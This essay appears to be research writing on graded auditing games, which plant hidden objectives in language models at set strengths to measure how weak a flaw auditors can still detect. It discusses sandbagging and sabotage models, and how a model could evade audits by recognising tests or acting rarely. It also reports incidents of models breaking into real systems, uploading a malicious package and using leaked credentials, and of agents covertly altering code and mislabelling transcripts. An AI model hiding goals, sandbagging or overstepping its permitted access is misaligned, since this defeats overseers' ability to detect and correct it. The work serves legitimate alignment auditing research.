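In the trial, the red team made only a token effort. The blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers by finding mistakes that looked deliberate, such as rounding to one decimal place when the task asked for two. For the final game, the red team trained its sandbaggers to copy a weaker model's actual mistakes, and gave two of the three benign models decoy habits. After the first phase, the blue team rated all three benign models more than 90% likely to be sandbagging. It was confident that only one of the five models, Cedar, should be deployed, but Cedar was a sandbagger.

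The red team put different amounts of effort into the two games, but the games do not form a scale of strength. The sandbagger that the blue team caught in the trial lost about 14 points on one test. Cedar lost between 15 and 37 points on three tests, which makes it the stronger sandbagger by this measure, yet it was harder to find. The games also used different decoys, tests and time limits.

In the second phase, the blue team trained Cedar on a single correct answer. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team raised its estimate that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team also cleared one benign model, but it lost confidence in its correct classification of Oak, the other sandbagger. It ran out of time before training Oak on the one task where Oak sandbagged, which later analysis suggests would probably have exposed it. A detection limit therefore depends on how many hours the auditors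 have, and a graded game should allow the same time at every strength.

### The red team has to hit a target

In a game with one strength, the red team only has to show that the flaw is big enough, but in a graded game it also has to show that the flaw is no bigger than intended. Much of its work becomes calibration, which means training a model, measuring the expression rate, adjusting the model and measuring again.

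The red team would need the most responses to measure the weakest versions. Suppose it wants to know each expression rate to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence, and the original model never shows the behaviour. It would need about 25 responses at a rate of 80% but about 1,800 at 5%. Measuring all five rungs of the ladder proposed earlier once would take about 3,200 responses, and the red team would probably need to do this several times.

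The sandbagging game's standard of proof could not reliably identify sandbagging on the lower rungs. Its statistical test compares a model's answers to the same 100 questions with and without the password. If a model gets five questions right only with the password and none right only without it, the exact form of the test gives p = 0.06, which is not significant. A benign model could also lose five points by accident, the same amount as this sandbagger. A graded game would need more questions and a stricter limit on accidental damage.

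Such damage can be as large as the planted effect. Oak solved 56% of a set of hacking puzzles before training, and afterwards solved 28% without the password and 41% with it. Of the 28 points it lost, 13 were sandbagging and 15 were apparently damage. Two of the benign models also lost about ten points on these puzzles, so the red team did not use those two models' puzzle results.

The red team would also need to calibrate the decoys. If a decoy habit appears in 30% of responses on every rung, it is less common than the planted behaviour on the top rung but six times as common on the bottom one. Auditors of the weakest model would probably find the decoy first and might stop there. The red team should set the same decoy rate on every rung and in the blank models, and the referee should report that rate with the detection limit. Running part of the game without decoys would show how much they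 affect the results.

A red team that wants to win also has a reason to make the planted objectives slightly too weak. The referee should therefore make the final measurements, using prompts that the red team has not seen. Anthropic built an agent that writes tests for a behaviour a researcher describes, which could automate some of this work. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with a planted behaviour from models without it. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours, so the agent might be least reliable when the planted objective is weakest.

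### The referee certifies the strengths and hides them

The referee gives each certified model a random name and does not tell the blue team how strongly its objective was planted or how many models are blank. The referee should also finalize the answer key and the judging rules before any audit starts.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, took these precautions. They planted flaws in models that predict how stroke patients will fare, then had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra look for them. While checking their plan, they found that one planted flaw had almost no effect, because it reversed a risk factor that the clean model barely used. They also found that their software's error messages could show the auditor the code that added the flaws. They fixed both problems before the first run, and after the runs they read every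 command the auditor had issued.

Scaling an adapter creates another possible leak. Suppose two rungs use the same preference adapter at strengths q₁ and q₂. An auditor who has both models can subtract one set of weights from the other:

W₁ − W₂ = (q₁ − q₂) · Δ_preference + (difference between the concealment adapters)

Comparing models that have the same objective planted at different strengths isolates much of the planted change, even without a clean reference model. This makes the sandbagging game's ban on comparing suspects even more important here. It would be safer to give each auditor only one version of an objective at a time and delete each model before handing over the next.

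The win conditions also need to change. In the sandbagging game, a blue team that gave a 70% probability of sandbagging was wrong whether the model was benign or not, because 70% is above 50% but below 90%. The team therefore had no reason to report moderate suspicion, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* notes that the team probably exaggerated its estimates to improve its chance of winning. Weak objectives should produce moderate suspicion more often, so a graded game loses information if auditors don't report it.

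The referee can use a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities, such as the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability that a model is planted and the truth, counted as 1 for a planted model and 0 for a blank one. Lower scores are better. An auditor who is 70% sure a model is planted expects a score of 0.21 if they say 70%, and 0.27 if they say 95%.

### A team that knows the answer cannot play again

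An auditor who finds unnecessary chocolate in one model's recipes at an expression rate of 80% will look for chocolate in the next model. About 60 recipes are then enough to detect it at an expression rate of 5%. The referee would be measuring how well auditors confirm a known answer, and the detection limit would look much too low.

Auditors can carry over ideas from one phase to the next even if nobody tells them the answer. The final sandbagging game used the same five models in both phases and did not reveal the results in between. The blue team's overall estimates for two benign models stayed at 92% and 95%. The second phase gave the team both extra time and permission to train the models, so we can't tell from the change in its results how much the training access alone helped.

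Red teams also learn from earlier games. Only one of the five people on the final blue team had played in the trial, but the red team used what it had learned there about which mistakes exposed its models' hidden objectives. A red team that builds the models at the different strengths one after another could also improve with each one, so it should finish all of them before the first audit.

There are three ways to arrange human teams, and the simplest is to give each strength to a separate team. No team can then carry an answer over from one model to another, but the results reflect the team's skill as well as the objective's strength. If the best team gets the model with the weakest objective, the detection curve could look flat.

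Alternatively, each team can audit a different objective at each strength. With five objectives and five strengths, the referee can rotate them so that every team sees each objective and each strength once, and every objective appears once at each strength. Differences in team skill and objective difficulty then average out. This requires 25 planted models instead of five. The teams could still learn the red team's general style, so the order of strengths should vary between teams.

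The last arrangement gives each team the same objective at every strength, starting with the weakest. The first strength at which a team finds the objective estimates that team's limit. Finding it spoils only the team's results on the stronger versions, where it would probably have found the objective anyway. But a team on its fourth model has had more time to think about the problem, so the estimate may be too low.

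False alarms cause trouble here as well. If a team has a 10% chance per audit of flagging a model without real evidence, it has a 27% chance of doing so at least once in its first three audits. The referee can reduce this problem by mixing in blank models and requiring the team to name the objective. Stopping as soon as the team succeeds would save time, but a team told to continue would then know its last answer was wrong. Completing the whole series avoids this.

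### What would the human game cost?

The first phase of the final sandbagging game allowed 160 person-hours for five models, or 32 per model. The table applies that rate to five teams, each of which also audits the same three blank models.

| Arrangement | Planted models | Audits | Person-hours | Results at each strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One team per strength | 5 | 20 | 640 | 1 |
| Five objectives in rotation | 25 | 40 | 1,280 | 5 |
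| One objective, weakest first | 5 | 40 | 1,280 | 5, but linked within each team |

The rotation is the best of these if the red team can build five suitable objectives. With four people per team, it would take 20 auditors 64 hours each, or eight working days. The red team would train five preference adapters, scale each to five strengths, and then run concealment training 25 times. The referee would have to certify 28 models, including the blanks.

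Even this would give only a rough curve. If all five teams succeeded at one strength, the true success rate could still be as low as 57%. Showing 80% reliability would take 16 straight successes, which means at least 16 teams and about 4,100 person-hours. That is more than two years of full-time work for one person, not counting the work of the red team and the referee.

### Two models, one of them clean

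A game with pairs of models has a control built into every audit. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared two similar models, one with a hidden flaw. The blue team had to pick the flawed model and work out what was wrong with it. The teams played six rounds, two with image classifiers and four with language models, and the red team provided hints.

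An auditor who learns nothing will still pick the flawed model in a pair half the time, so the success rate from guessing is known in advance. Excessive suspicion doesn't help, because the auditor has to choose one model. An auditor who detects the flaw in 80% of pairs and guesses in the rest will be right 90% of the time.

In the first round, the flawed classifier labeled images with a small red triangle as trucks. The blue team's most successful method altered images slightly in the direction that most increased each model's error, then compared the errors. It picked the right model in 82% of cases, and in every case once a hint had led the team to look only at trucks. Even this method could not reconstruct the triangle. Another method was right in 11 of 15 pairs, which could still be chance.

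The language-model rounds were harder. In one, the red team trained a model to claim that incurable diseases could be cured. After a hint to ask for stories about a person with cancer, the blue team noticed that one model wrote more happy endings, but it did not work out the hidden behaviour. The blue team had also noticed that only one of the models contained adapter layers, which is a clue to how the red team built the model, not to what it does. In a graded game, the referee should merge all adapters into the weights and give the blank models the same file format.

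Balappanawar and colleagues graded the hints in some rounds but not the strength of the flaws. A version that graded strength could pair the model at each level with a blank model that had the same kinds of training. The success rate should fall towards 50% as the objective gets weaker, and a method that stays near 50% at the strongest level probably does not work at all.

This design would be good for comparing methods but less useful for estimating how real audits would perform. A developer rarely has a clean version of the model it is worried about, and the auditor in this game knows that one of the two models is flawed. The referee should therefore also run some audits of single models.

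### Automated auditors make grading affordable

Investigator agents carry nothing over between runs, so the referee can use the same agent on the same objective at every strength. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, as the investigator for AuditBench's 11,648 audits. It wrote about 25,000 tokens per audit before submitting its guesses, or about 290 million tokens in total, excluding tool output.

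A graded game could need far fewer audits than AuditBench. Suppose the red team builds the five-rung ladder 16 times, with new training data and random seeds each time, and adds 60 blank models. Testing each of these 140 models four times with each of four sets of tools would take 2,240 audits, about a fifth of AuditBench's total. But with automated auditors, building the models would take more resources than auditing them, because the red team would have to train all 140 and the referee would have to certify them.

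In Liu and Yang's experiment, GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times, and for each flawed model it found the planted flaw either in all three audits or in none. Its 72 audits of flawed models therefore gave only as much information as 24 independent ones. If stronger investigators are generally this consistent, a graded game should use fewer runs per model and train more models instead.

### A better investigator moves the limit

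A detection limit measured with Claude Haiku 4.5 is specific to that agent, its tools and its token budget. Changing how agents work together can make a large difference. Anthropic more than tripled its success rate on the 2025 game by pooling parallel runs, where single runs tended to fixate on early hypotheses. The agents also relied heavily on interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data, so removing either could raise the detection limit even with the same model.

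New tools can help too. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model report what it has learned. With it, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of audits, compared with 53% for the next-best tool tested and 44% for the best white-box tool.

Liu and Yang provide the clearest recent result with a much stronger investigator, GPT-6 Astra, although the models it audited were not language models. They trained eight clean models on data from a stroke trial, then made 24 flawed copies. Astra could only submit patient data and read the predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%, with a 95% interval from 80% to 99%), and the median run took 16 minutes.

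The task was probably easier than finding a hidden objective. A script that Liu and Yang wrote to look for these kinds of flaw found all 24, and none of the models had learned to hide anything. Many of the flaws were also large. One kind lowered the predicted risk for a group of patients by 1.0 on the log-odds scale, enough to turn a 60% risk into 36%. Because the software adds this number to the model's output, an experimenter could change it to 0.5 or 0.25 without retraining the model. This would be one of the easiest ways to measure a real detection curve, though the curve would not be for a language model.

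The investigator also reported many problems that Liu and Yang had not planted. They had expected at most 10% of its reports to fail an automatic check, but 60% of the 1,089 checkable ones did. Most of those described real but small irregularities, and 15% of all checkable reports described something that was not in the model. This could become a serious problem in a graded game, because weaker planted flaws look more like the irregularities that every trained model has, and the auditor has no way to tell which ones the red team put there.

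Automated auditors of language models also raise false alarms. Prasanna and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a reply from an untrained Llama model and decide whether the model had a hidden behaviour. It correctly answered no in only 49% to 53% of attempts, depending on the instructions the Llama model received. The goals it reported were mostly vague and harmless-sounding. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden objective, and an auditor reports one in 90% of those models and 50% of the others. A report would then raise the probability of a hidden objective from 10% to only 17%.

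AuditBench's main results do not measure how often an agent reports a planted behaviour in a model that has none, because every model has one. In a graded game, the agent should be able to answer that it found nothing, and should give a probability for each guess.

These studies differ in both the investigator and the models it audits, so they do not show how far a stronger investigator would move the limit. To find out, the referee should run an older and a newer investigator on the same rungs with the same tools and budget. The referee can also use the older one as a fixed standard when the red team later adds models.

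A new investigator may not be completely blind, however. If researchers publish the planted objectives, descriptions of them may end up in the training data of later language models. AuditBench's behaviours are already public. Researchers who want a game to last several years should keep some objectives private, or replace them regularly.

### What human auditors still add

In December 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* concluded that people were still better than automated agents at detection. The sabotage game a month later showed one reason. The automated auditor missed two saboteurs in its overall results, although Treutlein and colleagues found that it had almost always flagged sabotage correctly in individual transcripts. The human auditor, who also does this job in Anthropic's real audits, read the highest-scoring transcripts. Scores for bizarre behaviour were particularly useful,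 even though they do not measure sabotage directly.

Anthropic's agents had related weaknesses. They sometimes lost track during long investigations in ways a person would not. The red-teaming agent produced many suspicious transcripts, which a person then had to review.

Having people read transcripts could become more important when the hidden objective is weak. A behaviour that appears in 1% of transcripts barely changes an average, but a reader can recognise it from a single clear example. A better agent might learn to do this too, and a graded game could test that by having people and agents judge the same transcripts.

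Human auditors are not a perfect standard either. In the sabotage game, the human auditor missed that one saboteur would state its plan when asked to continue the words "The next time I'm deployed". The sandbagging blue team had probes that correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, but did not trust them enough to rely on them.

Using agents to collect the evidence could greatly reduce the human time needed. The sabotage auditor took about 24 minutes per model, and at that pace the 40 audits in the rotation would take 16 hours instead of 1,280. Auditing models with weak, concealed objectives would surely take longer than auditing those overt saboteurs did.

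A sensible first game would run the agents at every strength, then give new human teams the two strengths on either side of the agents' detection limit. Half of those teams could start from the agents' transcripts and half from the model alone. If the teams with transcripts succeed where the agents failed, the agents are collecting the right evidence but misjudging it. If only the teams without transcripts succeed, reading the transcripts is leading people away from the objective.

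## What would a graded result say about an objective nobody planted?

Developers want a detection limit so they can draw conclusions about ordinary models. If an audit finds four in five objectives planted at a 10% expression rate in graded games, and then finds nothing in a new model, the new model probably has no objective that strong. This conclusion depends on how likely the model was to have such an objective before the audit, and on whether natural objectives are as easy to find as planted ones.

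### What a clean audit is worth

Let π be the probability of a hidden objective before the audit, p the chance that the audit finds one if it exists, and f the false-alarm rate. Bayes' rule gives

P(objective | clean audit) = π(1 − p) / [π(1 − p) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

The example at the start assumed that one model in ten has a hidden objective and that the audit raises no false alarms. Raising the false-alarm rate to 5% makes little difference. A clean result would then lower the probability of a hidden objective from 10% to about 1.2% if the audit finds 90% of objectives, but only to about 8.6% if it finds 20%.

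Nobody knows how strong a natural objective would be, so the developer needs the whole detection curve. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has a hidden objective, which is equally likely to be on any of the five rungs of the ladder proposed earlier. Suppose also that the audit finds 95%, 90%, 60%, 25% and 10% of objectives from the top rung to the bottom. A clean result then lowers the probability of an objective from 10% to 4.9%. The two weakest rungs account for 75% of the remaining probability, up from 40% before the audit.

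These figures assume that the curve for planted objectives also applies to natural ones. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance of that, and that otherwise the audit flags a model with a natural objective no more often than a blank one. A clean result from an audit that finds 90% of planted objectives then lowers the probability of a natural objective to 5.8%, and one from an audit that finds all of them lowers it to 5.3%. Past a certain point, more games with planted models add almost nothing, and the developer needs evidence about how planted and natural objectives differ.

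### Are planted objectives easier or harder to find?

Planted objectives are probably easier to find than natural ones. Narrow training leaves traces in a model's activations, and perplexity differencing often reveals planted behaviours outside their intended contexts. AuditBench's document-trained models learned from 40,000 documents about their own behaviour. When the investigator agent had a tool that made these models continue plain text, it succeeded in 86.6% of audits of models with the weaker concealment training and 82.6% with the stronger. A natural objective would not normally come with thousands of documents describing it.

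Treutlein and colleagues have a similar worry about their saboteurs. They produced the training examples by instructing a model to commit sabotage, then removed the instructions and the model's private reasoning. The auditing agent got some saboteurs to state their intentions by prefilling answers and reading their reasoning, but these methods might not work on a saboteur that arose in another way. The saboteurs also sabotaged some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them.

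Planted objectives could also be harder to find than ones nobody planted. In the sandbagging game, the red team trained models directly to give wrong answers, so the models did not need to work out when to underperform. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* points out that this rules out detection through the model's written reasoning, and that the models may have no clear concept that they are sandbagging. A model that underperformed for its own reasons might write those reasons down. It might also resist attempts to restore its performance, which the planted models did not.

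Concealment training can also make a planted objective unusually hard to find. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the Claude Mythos Preview model, argues that a harmful tendency left over from early training might never have appeared during later training. Nothing would then have penalised it, so it could be quite overt once an auditor found the right context. By contrast, a harmful goal that was active in most contexts and survived training would probably have come to look harmless.

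Some models have misalignment that falls between planted and natural. Anthropic trained four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 to be subtly misaligned, using realistic variants of its normal training. Its automated audit rated all four as less well aligned than their comparison models, and a brief human review found highly concerning deception in each. This is encouraging, but the review also found milder problems in all four comparison models. The results from Szablewski and colleagues are less encouraging, because two of the white-box tools they tested did consistently badly on integrated training, the most realistic method they compared.

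The bias therefore probably depends on the auditing method. Games with planted models are likely to make white-box tools and text continuation look more effective than they are, and could make methods that read the model's reasoning look less effective. So no single correction would convert a detection limit for planted objectives into one for natural objectives.

### A model that chooses when to act

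For a trained-in habit, the expression rate is a reasonable measure of strength. A model that puts chocolate in eight recipes out of ten probably does so whether or not anyone is checking. But a model that has a goal and understands its situation might hold back whenever it suspects a test. In that case,

expression under audit = P(thinks nobody is testing it) × P(acts if it thinks so)

Suppose the model would act on 40% of opportunities when it thinks nobody is testing it, but it believes this in only 1% of audit conversations. Its expression rate under audit is then 0.4%, and an auditor needs about 750 relevant responses for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour once. If the model gets better at recognising tests and mistakes only one audit conversation in 10,000 for real use, the auditor needs about 75,000. The goal is as strong as before, and the model would still act on 40% of opportunities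 in ordinary use if it recognised that the use was real.

Anthropic acknowledges an even harder case, in which a model decides that it cannot risk getting caught and either does nothing or acts only in ways that go unnoticed for months. The *Alignment Risk Update* also describes a scale, coherence, that would still register such a model. Misalignment is more coherent when a larger share of inputs triggers misaligned computation inside the model, whether or not the output looks harmful. A saboteur that rarely acts could score close to 100% with an expression rate close to zero. Measuring coherence would require near-perfect tools for reading a model's internals, so a referee cannot use it yet.

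Anthropic expects coherent misalignment to be easier to find than misalignment confined to a narrow context, because more inputs can bring it out. This is less convincing for a model that recognises tests. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog post about a later Anthropic report, thezvi objects that the narrow context could be one in which the model is confident that it is not being trained or evaluated. More audit conversations of the same kind would then help little.

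Anthropic trained one model to put bugs in code only after it had worked in several separate sessions with the same memory file. Nobody trained the model to conceal this behaviour, but Anthropic's audit missed it because the trigger never appeared. Anthropic's monitoring of models in use did detect the harmful behaviour, and its training monitors detected the data that had produced it.

Whether current models could hide a goal strategically is less clear. Anthropic tested several of the necessary skills in April 2026:

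- An investigator agent tried to extract a secret password over long conversations. None of the recent Claude models could keep it reliably.
- Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 could perform a harmless action at a chosen low rate if the prompt supplied an obvious source of randomness or a method for using one. Without that help, all the models tested stopped performing the action in realistic settings. Mythos Preview was worse at this than the two older models.
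- When told to attempt a secret side task only if confident of success, Mythos Preview attempted just one task in one test suite and went undetected about 35% of the time. The same instruction lowered its success rate in another suite.

These results suggest that Mythos Preview could not reliably carry out such a strategy. But a model with a hidden goal would have a reason to do badly on these tests. Anthropic considers deliberate underperformance unlikely but cannot rule it out. The results also may not hold for more capable models.

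Acting rarely is also harder than it sounds. Suppose a model has n good opportunities and acts on each independently with probability 1/n, the best choice if it wants to act exactly once. Its chance of doing so is

(1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹

which approaches 37% as n grows. The other 63% of the time, it never acts or acts at least twice, and a second attempt gives monitors another chance to catch it. A model that could keep track of its earlier attempts would not have this problem.

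A graded game could add a separate scale for strategic concealment. The red team would train several models to express the same objective equally often when they see no signs of a test, but to hide it in 0%, 50%, 90% or 99% of audit conversations. This would show how quickly an audit loses power as models get better at recognising it. The concealment would still be a trained rule rather than a decision the model reached from its goal.

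### Misbehaviour that nobody planted

Recent incidents provide a partial test of how audits perform on behaviour that nobody planted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Anthropic's pre-release audit had not indicated misalignment this severe.

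The tendency looks very weak or very strong, depending on where one measures it. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents, comprising six runs, or roughly one run in 24,000. At that rate, a random sample of 2,100 transcripts would have a 9% chance of containing one. But in a simulated security exercise that Anthropic built with similar features, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

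Another set of tests gave an intermediate rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute. That is 21%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 35%. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic had disabled the cyberattack safeguards it uses in general releases.

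An expression rate of 80% would put Mythos 5 near the top rung of the ladder. The audit apparently missed the behaviour because Anthropic had not tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. In a game, the referee knows which prompts are relevant and can measure the expression rate on them. With a natural objective, auditors may not think of the relevant prompts until something goes wrong, and a low detection limit on those prompts doesn't help if the audit never includes them.

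The incidents are weaker evidence about hidden objectives, because Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to conceal evidence. It had also seen milder forms of the same recklessness and biased reasoning before. But AI agents can conceal what they do even when nobody has planted an objective. In simulations described by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, agents covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later.

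The Mythos 5 incident also weakens the argument that a model's reasoning would reveal a natural objective. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first thought this explained its behaviour. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with stronger evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. One type of monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the incident because it treated the model's claims about a simulation as true.

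Other tests on natural behaviours are of limited help. Limited-parameter fine-tuning worked on a model that falsely said it had run code, but an automated search had already found that fault, and known faults are probably easier to find than ones auditors have missed.

### Planted models in developers' reports

Anthropic's 2026 reports use planted models to support claims about released ones. Its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 is structured much like the calculation above. Claim 1 covers prior expectations, Claim 2 covers the findings of the alignment assessment, and Claim 3 covers the model's inability to undermine that assessment. The exercises with planted models appear under Claim 3, as evidence that the audit would have worked.

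The *Alignment Risk Update* for Mythos Preview describes five sets of test models:

| Models | Source of the flaw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5, in the 2025 game | Training to pursue and hide an objective | Human investigators found it |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, with ten odd behaviours | Instructions, with no training | 7 of 10 found |
| Claude Sonnet 4, four versions | Realistic variants of normal training | 4 of 4 found |
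| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three versions | Training to sabotage Anthropic | 3 of 3 found |
| Memory-file model | Training to add bugs after several sessions | Missed |

These results cannot be combined into a detection curve, because the flaws, models and auditing methods all differ. Anthropic extensively optimised only the first model to make its flaw hard to discover. One of the three missed behaviours in Claude Sonnet 3.5 was passive sandbagging on research, which is easy to mistake for lack of ability and is one of the risks Anthropic most wants its audits to rule out.

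The *Alignment Risk Update* gives no numerical detection limit for these exercises, but it says the audit may miss behaviours that occur rarely or never in audits and internal use. The Opus 4.6 report, as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, says narrowly targeted bad behaviours would probably be "especially difficult to catch". Neither statement specifies how rare or narrow a behaviour has to be before the audit will probably miss it.

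In Claim 3.4, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) explicitly infers from a clean alignment assessment that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely. A graded game could quantify two of the report's limitations: models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes, and misalignment confined to particular contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

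Outside reviewers have had little opportunity to measure the audit's sensitivity. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. To check a detection limit, reviewers would need to plant objectives in models themselves and submit those models to Anthropic's audit.

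The sabotage game comes closest to measuring a detection limit. The auditing agent produced examples of sabotage even from models that committed blatant sabotage in fewer than 1% of responses on a set of ordinary users' coding tasks. The audit's detection limit could still be above 1%, because the agent wrote its own prompts and the same models sabotaged Anthropic's work more often. Treutlein and colleagues expect subtle underperformance to be much harder to catch, because an auditor would have to compare average results over many tasks, which they had not seen their automated agents do effectively.
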